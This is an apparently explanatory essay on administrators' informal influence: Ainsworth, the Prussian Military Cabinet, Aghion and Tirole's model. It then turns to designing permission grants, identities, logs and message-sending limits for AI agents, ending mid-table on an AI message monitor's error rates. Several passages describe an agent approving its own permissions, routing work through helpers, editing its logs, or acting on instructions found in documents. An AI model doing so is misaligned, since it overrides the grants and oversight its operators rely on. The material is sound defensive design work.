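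Aghion and Tirole show that a superior may gain by giving up the formal right to decide as well, because a subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to learn the subject properly. They expect a superior to delegate decisions that matter little to the superior and a good deal to the subordinate, and in which the superior can trust the subordinate's preferences.

There may also be more influence available than the formula suggests. Tannenbaum (1962), in *Control in Organizations*, argued that the total amount of influence in an organisation is not fixed, so one person can gain influence without another losing it. An excellent adjutant may have more influence than a poor one and still give the colonel far more control over the battalion, because fewer of the colonel's orders get lost.

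But α is hard to observe. A commander who studies fewer matters has fewer chances to discover where the assistant's preferences differ from their own, and may still believe α is 0.9 long after it has fallen.

#### What the model leaves out

Each person in the model learns everything or nothing. Real commanders usually know something, and often they know enough to spot a terrible proposal but not a mediocre one. The model's commander also approves recommendations blindly because, on average, they do some good. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that this changes if one of the options would harm the superior. If the subordinate can provide evidence that the superior can verify, the superior can refuse to approve anything until that evidence rules out the harmful option. This habit is useful for a busy commander because it takes much less time than mastering the whole matter.

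The assumption that the two people investigate separately is the one that fits an adjutant's office worst. A commander often learns about a matter from the adjutant's summary. If the summary is slanted, the commander may feel fully informed and confidently make the choice it favours. This would count as the commander's own decision under the formula, which can therefore understate the adjutant's influence.

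Commanders can approve or reject only the recommendations that reach them. When the adjutant tells the companies that the colonel wants numbers by noon, the colonel has no recommendation to review. The same is true when the adjutant doesn't schedule time for the colonel to hear a complaint.

The assistant in the model cares about which option is chosen. *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents* (Dessein and Holden, 2017) analyses organisations whose members also get a private benefit from making decisions. An adjutant of that kind might keep control of the duty roster without caring who is on it.

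Given these gaps, the 28 and 86 per cent figures are best read as an illustration of how far control can shift while the grant of authority stays the same, not as estimates for any real headquarters.

### Fred Ainsworth and the War Department's files

Ainsworth was an army surgeon who became the dominant figure in the US War Department, largely by improving its record-keeping. In the 1880s the department had to check the military history of every Civil War veteran who claimed a pension. Its clerks were falling years behind, and the old rolls were crumbling from use. *A Soldier-Archivist and His Records*, an article in *American Archivist* (1941), describes how Ainsworth took over the surgeon general's Record and Pension Division in July 1886 and cleared the backlog in four months.

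Ainsworth then had clerks copy each entry about a soldier onto a separate card and file all of that soldier's cards together. His office eventually produced about 62 million cards. According to the article, they made him "indispensable" to the many people who needed the information, including members of Congress, who had bundles of requests from constituents with pension claims. The Grand Army of the Republic, the Union veterans' association, was pleased with the quick and accurate answers, and Congress liked saving on clerks' salaries.

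Ainsworth's original job was to keep records and answer pension enquiries. Within three years he headed an office that combined the surgeon general's and adjutant general's records, and the office later became almost independent of the department. It could absorb other agencies' records whenever he thought they belonged in his collection. He also decided who could read the records. He regarded soldiers' histories as confidential and ordinarily refused to let scholars see even the files of the defunct Confederate government.

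Ainsworth's formal powers also grew when he became military secretary in 1904 and adjutant general in 1907. He is therefore an imperfect example of an administrator gaining influence while his formal authority stays the same. Congress and his superiors kept expanding his authority, partly because he was already hard to do without, so his case also shows that informal influence can lead to formal authority.

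Ainsworth also had influence that went beyond his formal duties. *Secretary Stimson and the Army Reforms, 1911-1913* (Eyck, 1971) describes him as the primary link between the Army and Congress, and the chairmen of both military committees were among his best friends. His position resembled that of Aghion and Tirole's subordinate with several superiors. A Secretary of War who wanted to restrain Ainsworth also had to deal with the legislators who depended on him.

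Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power* (2017), a report on research by Jin Li, Niko Matouschek and Michael Powell, describes how rewards that made sense when a business gave them can later leave a team with too much power. The retailer Sears, for example, was still producing a money-losing mail-order catalogue in the early 1990s, although analysts had argued for years that it should invest in its shops. Similarly, Ainsworth had earned his early promotions, but he still held the power they brought when the Army's needs changed.

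#### The fight with Leonard Wood

The Army had acquired a General Staff in 1903, and its chief was supposed to supervise the older departments, but the law did not fully define that supervision. When Leonard Wood became Chief of Staff in 1910, he took it to cover Ainsworth's department, while Ainsworth regarded Wood's instructions as an intrusion. In September 1911 Wood asked Ainsworth to recommend commanders for the recruiting depots only from a list Wood had prepared. Ainsworth had other candidates in mind and accused Wood of usurping his control.

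In December, Wood asked for any written objections to replacing the muster rolls with a record that would move with each soldier. Ainsworth's system depended on the muster rolls, which were lists of soldiers. He replied only after repeated reminders, and his elaborate reply referred to "incompetent amateurs". Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, took this personally. With President Taft's support, Stimson suspended Ainsworth on 14 February 1912 and prepared to court-martial him.

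Powerful members of Congress intervened, and Ainsworth retired instead of facing a court-martial. The newspaper report *Taft Removes Ainsworth* (1912) had said the court-martial would go ahead, and presented his removal as the outcome of a long struggle for control between the Army's line and its staff.

His influence continued after he left. Within two days the House had passed an Army funding bill with several provisions that Stimson opposed. A later version contained a clause that, as former Secretary of War Elihu Root put it, meant nobody with the initials "L. W." could be Chief of Staff. Taft vetoed the bill in June. Congress passed one acceptable to the War Department in August, six months after the suspension.

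Stimson could check Ainsworth because he still had the formal authority to suspend him and was willing to accept the political consequences. The immediate cause of the suspension, though, was Ainsworth's tone. If Ainsworth had sent the same technical objections in a polite memorandum, Stimson would have had a much weaker case, and Ainsworth might have kept his post and his muster rolls for years.

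Ainsworth may also have been right about some of it. Eyck, who held a professorship named after Stimson, plainly sympathises with the reformers, but he concedes that Ainsworth's insults weakened a technically effective reply. An administrator who defends an office's territory sometimes knows things that the reformers do not.

### The Prussian Military Cabinet

Ainsworth's power rested on files and friends in Congress, while the Prussian Military Cabinet relied much more on access to the king. The cabinet grew out of the army's personnel department after the reforms of 1809, and the king formally established it in June 1814 to handle officer personnel matters. Its chief was often also the king's adjutant general, a title that in Prussia meant the monarch's chief aide-de-camp.

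The Cabinet's chief answered only to the king and reported to him in person. After Prussia's king became German emperor in 1871, the Cabinet's powers expanded. Its chief handled the emperor's normal communications with the other military authorities, and was the only officer who met him several times a week. He could therefore summarise other people's business for the emperor, decide when to raise it, and tell them afterwards what the emperor wanted. Because the Cabinet also dealt with officers' careers, those people had good reason not to offend him.

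Personal trust mattered a great deal. Edwin von Manteuffel, who headed the Cabinet from 1857 to 1865, had won King Frederick William IV's confidence as an aide during the revolution of 1848. In 1861 the Liberal politician Karl Twesten attacked him in a pamphlet. Manteuffel wounded Twesten in a duel, then insisted on serving a short prison term for it. Prussia did have the kind of public criticism Weber valued, but criticizing the king's closest officers could be dangerous.

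Chiefs also stayed a long time. Only seven men held the post between 1857 and 1918, and Emil von Albedyll held it for seventeen years. Under Wilhelm II, the last emperor, the Cabinet's work expanded from personnel matters to all kinds of military business. Its constitutional position remained unclear, so opponents could not show that it had crossed a definite limit.

It is harder to say whose power had grown. The Cabinet had great influence on Wilhelm I and even more on Wilhelm II, but it was also the monarch's personal instrument. An emperor who wanted to manage the army without going through his ministers had good reason to enlarge it. It may have taken power mostly from the ministers, with the emperor's full approval. A director's assistant can similarly gain power over department heads while fully obeying the director. To people below the director, this can look much like an assistant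 steering the director.

During the First World War, the Cabinet lost favour to the army's Third Supreme Command under Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff, whose standing it could not match. When the monarchy fell, access to the monarch lost its value. These events, rather than any rule or inspection, ended the Cabinet's influence. In December 1918 it became the personnel office of the War Ministry, a role close to the one it had started with a century earlier.

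### What is known about ordinary adjutants

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often administrators gain influence in these ways. *A Soldier-Archivist and His Records* calls Ainsworth a "unique man in a unique job", which is why archivists were still discussing him decades later. Hardly anyone writes a biography of a captain who kept a battalion's rosters for eighteen months. The two cases show that administrators can gain great influence by these routes, but history books would contain much the same stories whether one in ten adjutants did so or one in ten thousand.

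There is little direct evidence about ordinary adjutants. Manuals set out their duties, and serving officers trade advice on how to perform them, but there seems to be no study of how often commanders follow their adjutants' recommendations, or how often they would have chosen differently after reading the whole file. The secretaries and hospital attendants Mechanic described are probably the nearest substitute, since they held ordinary jobs. But he set out to explain cases in which such people had power, so his paper cannot show how common those cases are.

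An ordinary adjutant faces limits that Ainsworth and the Prussian chiefs largely escaped. The executive officer sees much of the same paperwork. Company commanders meet the colonel at training and in the mess, where they can complain about the adjutant without making an appointment. The colonel has usually spent years around personnel work and can often tell when a summary looks odd. The Army also has other officers who can do the adjutant's job.

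Even a closely supervised adjutant writes the summaries and drafts the letters. Modest influence is probably very common and domination rare, but even modest influence matters to the people it affects. An adjutant's slight preference for tidy paperwork may determine who gets leave at Christmas, and will do so again the next year if nobody complains.

Short postings probably limit this influence more than anything else. A new adjutant has to learn the files and has no past favours to call in. Ainsworth, by contrast, spent nearly twenty-six years with the Army's records.

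## Giving an AI agent limited administrative permissions

A delegation letter works only if the adjutant follows it and colleagues notice when the adjutant's correspondence goes beyond it. An organisation can enforce some limits more firmly on an AI agent, because the agent reaches every record through software that can refuse a request. But somebody must first turn the delegation letter into rules that software can check, and some of its meaning can be lost in the process.

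### Borrowed accounts and separate identities

The quickest way to put an agent to work is to let it log in as someone who already has access. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a common practice that weakens accountability.

Suppose a hospital director's agent uses the director's account, and a nurse is removed from the night roster. The log shows only the director's name, but the director, the agent or anyone else with the password could have made the change. The hospital has lost what security specialists call non-repudiation, meaning proof of who did something that is strong enough to stop the person denying it later, so the director could make a change and blame the agent for it.

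Borrowed accounts also hide an agent's identity from the services it uses. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives it a doctor's access to all the patient records, including a video with a specialist's spoken comments. The agent can only process text, so it bases its diagnosis on the other records, and the doctor may rely on that diagnosis. If the credentials had identified a text-only agent, the portal could have flagged the video for a person to review.

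NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the person or system operating it. The log can then record that the agent changed the roster on the director's behalf, much as the phrase "By direction" shows that an adjutant signed for a commander.

Giving the agent a separate identity also creates problems. An agent using a borrowed account can do no more than the account's owner, but an agent with its own account that serves a whole office may need wider access than most of its users. A clerk could then ask the agent to read out a file that the clerk is not allowed to open. Staff may also start to hold the agent responsible for its mistakes. The Army's auto-pen rule makes an individual responsible for every use of the machine, and an agent's account should likewise name a responsible person.

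An account can also keep its name while the system behind it changes. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, a proposal written for decentralised finance, warn that someone could register an agent, let it build up a good reputation, and then secretly swap its model. In a hospital the swap would more likely be a routine upgrade by the supplier, but the director would still have a different agent using the same account. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a short-lived identity for each agent, tied to facts such as a signature of its current code and model, with a fresh check at every critical operation. The Navy Reserve's instruction on signing suggests a simpler safeguard, because it allows a post to carry signature authority but requires a new letter for each new holder. An organisation could require a new letter for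 each new model.

### The parts of a grant

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a review of recent research, uses "permission" to mean one specific operation or kind of access that the rules allow. A grant gives an agent part of a user's authority under stated conditions. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation or of an addition to the grant.

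A grant for a hospital agent that handles leave might look like this:

```
Agent:          leave-admin-1, model version of 1 December 2026
Issued by:      the hospital director
Acts for:       the director; ward managers, for their own wards
May:            read leave balances, leave requests and rosters
                draft leave notices
                record a decision that a manager has entered
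Conditions:     hospital network only
Expires:        31 March 2027
Revocable by:   the director or the head of information security
May pass on:    reading only, to one helper agent, for up to an hour
May be changed: by the director, with the records manager's agreement
```

Most of these lines have an equivalent in a delegation letter, but software has to apply each one without guessing what the director meant.

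The grant names the agent's principals, the people it may act for. Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that an agent should have its own identity but act only under a user's delegation. Their idea of delegation comes from contract law, where a delegator hands a duty to a delegate, who performs it for someone entitled to receive it. In the hospital, that person might be a nurse waiting to hear about leave. Their framework defines several types of delegation and sets out what each implies for the agent's permissions and accountability, since an agent need not inherit all of its user's permissions.

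Ibrahim and Li think it is infeasible to list every operation an agent may perform, because agents come up with actions nobody listed. They prefer to limit the resources an agent can reach, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets. This makes sense for a general assistant, but an agent administrator has few duties, so a short list of operations is practical and probably safer. The Marine Corps records branch, for example, may sign only a few named kinds of reply.

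A grant can carry conditions, which the software checks when the agent makes a request, so an agent with a valid grant may still fail the check. In one of Ibrahim and Li's examples, an employee lets an agent read her mailbox only inside the corporate network. Conditions work well when they depend on facts a computer can observe, such as the time or the network. A condition such as "only for routine matters" would need a person or another model to judge each case.

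An agent's administrative permissions may reasonably last for months, but the credentials it uses to exercise them should expire sooner. Agents commonly carry access tokens, which software presents to show it has permission. Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires, and NIST points out that people often leave long-lived tokens and keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

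Revoking a grant mostly affects what the agent does next. Zhou and Zhang explain that revocation can block future reads of a data source, but the agent may still hold copies of what it has read. A request the agent has already submitted may go through unless the service handling it can cancel it. Nobody can recall information that has reached its recipient. If a request timed out, the hospital may not know whether it took effect until someone checks with the service.

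Access can also survive a revocation if two separate sources granted it. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that keeps access to a shared agent open as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. That suits an agent with several legitimate users, but a director who withdraws a grant after a serious mistake should also check whether the personnel department issued another.

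When an agent hands part of its work to a helper agent, the usual rule is that it cannot give the helper more authority than it has itself. Some designs enforce this with cryptography. CAPMAS, another system in the review, uses tokens whose permissions an agent can restrict, but not expand, before passing them on.

An agent's helpers can together exceed the user's limit even if each helper has narrow permissions. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user authorises an agent to buy one item, and the agent gives two helpers permission to buy one item each. Both helpers obey their limits, but the user ends up with two items. To prevent this, the system has to check the remaining allowance and reserve it in a single step, before either helper buys. An agent working alone can also buy twice if it repeats a purchase after a timeout, because the original order may have succeeded.

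Misunderstandings can also pass down the chain. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on human organisations, where it means the range of instructions people carry out without thinking about them. They worry that agents will comply with anything that breaks no explicit rule, and so pass on small errors about what the user wanted without questioning them. They want agents to query an ambiguous request even when the rules allow it. Until agents do this reliably, an office would do well to forbid them to delegate further, except for short, read-only jobs.

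An agent reads many documents, and some will contain claims about what it may do. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps an agent make a permitted choice from authority to permit something new. If the agent's permissions allow it to send a report to a partner's contact, it can use a trusted directory to find out that the contact is Alice. If a document contains an instruction to copy Bob as well, that would be a new disclosure, which needs approval from someone entitled to give it. Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a policy, requires approval before the policy can expand.

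### The intersection formula

The basic rule for an agent with its own identity is that an action must pass three tests at once:

```
allowed actions = agent's ceiling ∩ principal's rights ∩ needs of the current task
```

The symbol ∩ means that an action is allowed only if it belongs to every set. The ceiling is the most the agent may ever do, whoever is using it. The principal's rights are those of the person the agent is acting for at that moment. The last set contains only what the current task requires.

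Suppose the manager of Ward 6 asks the leave agent to find cover for a Saturday shift. Four possible actions show how each part of the formula contributes:

| Action | In the agent's ceiling? | In the manager's rights? | Needed for the task? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Ward 6's roster for Saturday | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read Ward 7's roster to find a spare nurse | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
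| Assign a nurse to the shift | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Draft a leave notice for Ward 6 | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

The check on the manager's rights prevents the manager from using the agent to look into other wards. The agent also needs the ceiling, because otherwise it would gain the power to assign staff whenever a manager with that power used it.

The needs of the task are the least reliable part, because they depend on how the agent decides to do the job. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways of preparing the same report. The agent can process approved records locally, or it can fetch a broader dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan, although the user could have had an adequate report with much less disclosure. They therefore want the agent to look first for a plan that fits the existing grant:

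```
choose an adequate plan π such that A(π) ⊆ G
```

Here A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires, G is the set currently granted, and ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. If the agent finds no plan that stays within G, it can ask for a specific additional permission or offer a reduced result.

Some systems use a language model to choose the permissions that match a task. If the model chooses too many, the ceiling and the principal's rights still limit the agent's access. The task test is useful for reducing routine exposure, but an organisation shouldn't depend on it to keep an agent out of medical records.

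### How a service checks the agent's authority

The leave system needs some way to establish that a request comes from the agent and falls within the grant. South and colleagues propose extending two existing standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give an application limited access to another service without handing over a password, and OpenID Connect adds confirmation of who the user is. Their procedure would work like this:

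1. The director logs in to an identity provider, a service that confirms who its users are.
2. The director registers the agent there as a delegate.
3. The director issues a delegation token that authorises the agent to carry out certain tasks on the director's behalf.
4. The agent presents its credentials to the leave system, which can verify them with the provider.

The leave system can then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, identify whom the agent represents, and check whether that person has granted the required permission. South and colleagues call this authenticated delegation. They also suggest separate credentials for separate settings, so that an assistant cannot use information from work documents to fill in its user's personal forms.

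Ibrahim and Li object that an OAuth token stays fixed once issued, while an agent's circumstances change during a task. They add that the standard was never meant for long chains of agents delegating to each other. They propose keeping a live map of relationships among users, agents and records, and checking it at each request. The new rules about agents are added to the organisation's existing access rules, and a request has to satisfy both. If the hospital already prevents ward managers from opening each other's files, nobody has to write that rule again for the agents.

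Either method can fail when somebody translates the director's wishes into credentials. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one approved summary to Alice, and the written policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential that permits sending mail but omits the limits on content and recipient. Although each component works as designed, the mail service would accept this credential as genuine and deliver any message to anyone.

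Under Zhou and Zhang's test, the agent's credentials and checks must together allow only what the approved policy permits. Software can check this only if the policy and the effects of each tool are stated precisely enough. A director can apply a rougher version of the test by asking what the agent could do with its current credentials if it ignored all its instructions.

### A permission table for an agent administrator

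An agent that handled all of an office's routine work would need broader permissions than the leave agent. In the table below, "read" lets the agent see material, "draft" lets it prepare something for a person to complete, and "execute" lets it act without asking each time.

| Material | Read | Draft | Execute | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave records | Balances, requests and past decisions | Leave notices | Enter a decision that a manager has recorded | Approve or refuse leave |
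| Calendars | Free and busy times | Changes to the director's diary | Book rooms; fill open appointments in order of request | Refuse or postpone someone who asks to see the director |
| Access requests | Pending requests from staff | A summary for whoever controls the records | Forward a complete request to that person | Approve any request, including its own |
| Personnel files | The fields a current task needs | Corrections for a records clerk to enter | Nothing | Open medical or disciplinary records; change any entry |
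| Its own logs | Entries about its own actions | A note explaining an error | Nothing | Edit or delete entries; pause logging; shorten how long entries are kept |

The line between drafting and executing follows *Intelligent AI Delegation*, in which Tomašev and colleagues argue that irreversible actions, such as sending an external email or deleting a database, need stricter limits than drafting an email or flagging a database entry. They also consider how easily someone can verify the result and how much sensitive background the task requires. Entering a leave decision does well on all three tests, since a clerk can compare it with the manager's entry and reverse it. Changing a personnel file does worse, because a wrong date may affect a promotion before anyone notices.

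An agent that is only permitted to enter managers' leave decisions can still approve leave in practice by typing "approved" into the record. The leave system should therefore accept an entry only if it matches a decision made under the manager's own account.

An adjutant who controls the commander's diary also controls who reaches the commander first, so calendar access is riskier than it looks. For this reason, the agent may fill the director's open appointments only in order of request. Someone with an urgent matter will sometimes have to wait behind someone with a trivial one. A human assistant can decide those cases, and the director then knows who made the choice.

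### Why the agent must not control its permissions or records

An agent that can approve its own permissions has no real limits, because it can move any action out of the table's forbidden column. If it were barred only from approving requests in its own name, it could still approve wider access for a helper agent and give the helper the work. The table therefore bars it from approving anyone's permission requests. The Marine Corps ban on signing mail designations "By direction" guards against the same problem.

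The agent can still tell the director that a task failed because it lacked access, and ask for that access. Such requests should be rare and specific, and Zhou and Zhang suggest that the agent explain what the added access would permit and whether a less intrusive method exists. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who receive constant requests start clicking "allow" to keep the work moving. A director who does this has effectively let the agent approve its own permissions, even though the log records every approval under the director's name.

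The log needs equal protection because it may be the only evidence of what the agent did. An agent could damage it without trying to hide anything. For example, an agent told to tidy up duplicate records might delete two similar entries that show it sent the same request twice. The software that carries out the agent's actions should therefore write the log automatically to a system the agent's account cannot alter, preferably one run by different staff. If the agent finds a mistake, it can add a note and leave the original entry alone.

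Each entry should also identify the version of the grant in force at the time. Otherwise, an inspector who finds that the agent opened a disciplinary file in February can't tell whether it had permission to do so then.

### Prototypes, proofs and standards

The case for these methods rests more on design arguments and proofs than on experience using them in offices. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* is a position paper. South and colleagues found that related prototypes mostly handled authentication and basic scopes, and often relied on one-time browser approval, which may not scale as agents use more tools. *Intelligent AI Delegation* also proposes a framework for others to build on.

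Ibrahim and Li built their system on OpenFGA, an open-source tool for relationship-based access rules, and published the code. They measured how much time the extra checks took on large synthetic sets of access rules. They also supply proofs that their additions preserve existing rules and that the system authorises agents soundly. These proofs are valuable because they cover every case within the model, but they can't show whether a hospital director would write the right rules.

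Other results have similar conditions. Zhou and Zhang report that a system called Bounded Agents keeps a history of each session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions, but its guarantee depends on adequate restrictions and on the system deciding requests one at a time. Cryptographic limits on further delegation work only if services verify the tokens.

Zhou and Zhang list five areas where research is unfinished:

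- finding a workable plan without giving the agent too much access or asking the user too often
- keeping track of who said what, and who approved what, when agents summarise documents or pass them on
- describing a tool's hidden effects, such as a service that begins forwarding data elsewhere after an update
- recovering and revoking actions across services that differ in what they can cancel or report
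- building tests that allow for several legitimate ways of doing a task

An AI agent may finish every task in a trial correctly while holding access it never used. Zhou and Zhang want tests to count the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as those that occur. A successful trial, or a first month without incidents, is therefore little help to a buyer in judging whether an agent administrator's permissions are too wide.

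Government guidance is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from February, describes a possible NIST project on applying identity standards to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST followed the August post on borrowed accounts with a second post in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

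*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project page from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI". The centre has released a summary of the comments and is still asking whether a demonstration is the best next step. Organisations can already use short-lived tokens and narrow scopes, both of which NIST recommends, but they will have to work out for themselves most of the permissions to grant an administrator.

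### Unwanted results from permitted actions

Even a well-enforced grant mostly restricts actions one at a time, and harmless actions can add up to a forbidden result. The agent in the table is not allowed to open medical records, but it is allowed to read leave records and calendars. A nurse who takes every third Tuesday off and blocks out the next morning is probably having regular treatment. If the agent mentions this in a summary for the director, it has disclosed medical information without opening a medical record.

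Systems that track information flow are designed to prevent this by labeling data and anything derived from it. A rule could then keep anything derived from sick-leave dates out of the director's summaries. But someone has to foresee that leave dates reveal health, and a strict rule would also block an ordinary warning that the ward will be short of staff on Tuesdays.

Small exceptions make the problem harder. Suppose the director gives the agent access to evaluations so it can finish one award recommendation, and the agent later takes over address corrections while a clerk is ill. Each change is sensible and properly approved, but nobody removes it afterwards. Eight permissions form 28 possible pairs and twelve form 66, so adding four more than doubles the number of pairs someone would need to consider. An expiry date on each exception helps if people don't renew it automatically.

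Permissions are least effective against influence that an agent exerts through actions it is allowed to take. Like an adjutant, an agent that summarises six leave requests can favour one nurse through the order of the list or the reply it drafts. The intersection formula allows this because the agent is only reading and drafting.

An organisation can remove some of this discretion by having ordinary software list requests in order of arrival and by requiring blank decision forms instead of drafted answers. It could also limit what the agent may read. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this lowers e, the chance that the agent fully understands a matter, which gives the director more reason to study matters personally. But limiting access also makes the agent's help less valuable, and a director without spare time may keep signing whatever the agent prepares.

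## When an AI agent writes and sends official messages

Unlike a leave system, an email account has no separate permission for making decisions, so an agent allowed to send a reminder or an apology can also send a new rule to every ward. Zhou and Zhang point out that access to a document doesn't have to include authority to send it to anyone. An agent with that authority still needs limits on what it may say.

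Whether a message sets policy depends partly on who appears to have sent it. "Please send next month's roster by Thursday" is a request when it comes from a records clerk. If it comes from an agent in the hospital director's office, ward managers will probably treat Thursday as a deadline and assume it applies the following month too. Software that reads only the text cannot tell these two messages apart.

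A message's effect also depends on how the recipient takes it. Suppose the agent tells the manager of Ward 6 that leave requests from her ward often arrive late. The agent may only mean to report a fact, but a manager who worries about her standing may start refusing late requests. Her nurses then have to follow a stricter rule that the director never made.

Messages that look harmless individually can also add up to a policy. A nurse asks whether she can carry five days' leave into next year. The written rules don't cover this, and the agent replies that it is usually fine. Over the winter it gives thirty other nurses the same answer. By March the hospital in effect has a carry-over policy, because staff have planned around it and would be angry to lose it.

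The US naval services deal with part of this problem by keeping policy out of email. Semper Admin Portal's *Electronic Mail and Classification*, a guide for Marine Corps offices, allows email for routine coordination but requires a formal letter for policy-level subjects. The commander or a designee approves any email that gives the unit's position to higher headquarters or outsiders. A hospital could similarly tell its staff that no message from the agent's address can change a rule. A cautious ward manager may still comply with the Thursday deadline, because ignoring the director's office feels riskier than obeying it.

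### Four levels of sending authority

An organisation can choose a level of delegation between barring an agent from sending messages and letting it send any message. The table sets out four levels. At each level, a label shows on whose behalf the message is sent, as an authority line does in military correspondence.

| Level | What the agent may do | What the label should state | How a recipient can check it |
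|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | Write text for a person to edit and send | The name of the person sending it | Ask that person |
| Fixed forms | Fill in approved wording and send it | The form, who approved its wording, and the decision it reports | Look up the decision |
| Routine replies | Answer questions on listed subjects in its own words | That an AI agent wrote it, which rule it relies on, and whom to contact | Read the published rule |
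| Taskings in a named person's words | Pass on an instruction that the person has approved | The person's name, exact words, chosen recipients and time of approval | Open the approval record or call the person's office |

#### Draft only

Whoever sends a message adopts it as their own. Recipients don't need to know that an agent typed it, just as they don't need to know which clerk typed a colonel's letters, though some organisations will want to tell them an agent was used.

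The sender needs a more detailed label than the recipient does, one that marks every statement the agent did not take from a record. If a draft reads "Your leave is approved for 3 to 14 March. Please give more notice in future," the dates come from the leave system, but the agent added the request for more notice. The sender should think about that request before sending it.

#### Fixed forms

Someone approves the wording once, and the agent then sends it many times. A leave confirmation might end like this:

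```
Sent by leave-admin-1, an AI agent.
Form LV-3, version 2. Wording approved by the director.
Reports decision 48211, entered by the manager of Ward 6.
This message cannot grant, refuse or change leave.
```

The nurse can look up decision 48211 and see whether it matches. But a form limits the agent only if its blanks do. A "remarks" box would let the agent write anything, and a blank for a deadline would let it set one. Ordinary software should therefore fill the blanks from records, leaving the agent to choose the form and the recipient. The agent would still have some influence, because it could send reminders to Ward 6 and not to Ward 7.

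#### Routine replies

People's questions vary too much for forms to answer them all, so some replies will have to be free text. The Marine Corps records branch's short list of permitted subjects is a good model for limiting what those replies cover. The agent might answer questions about leave balances, how to file a request, and what the published rules say. The label on its reply should cite the rule by number and date, and the nurse should be able to open that rule without going through the agent.

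When the rules don't answer a question, the agent should say so and pass it to a person. Otherwise it will make policy by filling the gap itself. But the agent may not notice the gap, and its tone may not warn the reader. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, points out that people admit ignorance or hedge in ways their colleagues have learned to read. Current AI systems write with much the same fluency whether or not they have good grounds for what they say.

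#### Taskings in a named person's words

Sending taskings sounds like the most dangerous of these powers, but it can be narrower than answering routine questions, because the agent supplies none of the content. Suppose the director, Dr Osei, approves a short instruction to twelve wards:

```
FOR THE DIRECTOR, DR A. OSEI

"Please tell me by noon on Friday how many of your staff
have not had this year's flu vaccination."

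Approved by Dr Osei on 7 December at 09:14, for Wards 1 to 12.
Sent unchanged by leave-admin-1, an AI agent.
```

The agent needs Dr Osei to approve the message as a tasking, and quoting her is not enough. A colonel who remarks that dental figures would be useful has not ordered four companies to stop work and collect them. If an agent could turn any sentence from a meeting transcript into an instruction, it would be choosing which of the director's remarks became orders.

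SUDP, a system in Zhou and Zhang's review, ties a user's approval to a standard description of one operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out the operation only if it matches that description. For a tasking, the description could include the text, recipients and deadline, so the agent could not add a ward or move the deadline from Friday to Thursday after approval. The custodian should also check the approval just before sending, in case Dr Osei withdrew it while the message was queued.

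### How recipients can trust a label

Anyone can type "FOR THE DIRECTOR" at the top of an email. Naval offices require senders to sign official email digitally with an identity card. The sender's software computes the signature from the message and a secret key, and the recipient's software uses the matching public key to check who signed the message and whether anyone has altered it since.

A digital signature shows which account sent a message, but not whether that account had authority to say what it said. An agent that held its own key could sign a false label, and the signature would still be valid. A safer arrangement keeps the key in a separate sending service:

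1. The agent submits the text, the recipients and the level it is using, together with the form number, rule or approval that supports the message.
2. The service compares these with the agent's grant and the organisation's records.
3. If they match, the service writes the label and signs the whole message.
4. The recipient's mail program checks the signature, and a link in the label opens the supporting record in a system the agent cannot edit.

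Outsiders may not have access to those records, so they need a phone number or web page to check that a message is genuine. They should get the number from the hospital's website rather than from the message, since an impostor would include their own number.

The service can check fixed forms and taskings exactly against their approved wording. For a routine reply, it can confirm that the cited rule exists and that the recipient is permitted, but deciding whether the reply goes further than the rule requires judgment.

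### What an automatic check lets through

An organisation could have another AI model read every outgoing message and hold any that seems to set policy. Suppose an office sends 500 messages a day, of which 2% set policy, and the model catches 95% of those and wrongly holds 5% of the rest. These figures are invented, but they describe a fairly good check.

```
messages that set policy    500 × 0.02  = 10
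caught by the check         10 × 0.95   = 9.5
missed by the check         10 - 9.5    = 0.5
routine messages            500 - 10    = 490
routine messages held       490 × 0.05  = 24.5
```

The check lets one policy message through every two days, or about 125 in a year of 250 working days. It also holds about 25 routine messages a day.

The human reviewer therefore receives 34 held messages a day. Only 28% of them set policy, so the right response to about seven in ten is to release them. At three minutes each, reviewing them all takes an hour and forty minutes. A busy reviewer will soon start releasing messages after a glance, which can do more damage than the check's own errors. If the reviewer wrongly releases one in ten of the held policy messages, another 0.95 go out each day, almost twice as many as the check misses.

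The table compares this check with a stricter one that catches 99% of policy messages but wrongly holds 20% of the rest.

| Check and reviewer | Messages held per day | Share of held messages that set policy | Policy messages sent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original check, reviewer misses none | 34 | 28% | 0.5 |
| Original check, reviewer misses 10% | 34 | 28% | 1.45 |
| Stricter check, reviewer misses 10% | 108 | 9% | 1.09 |
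| Stricter check, reviewer misses 20% | 108 | 9% | 2.08 |

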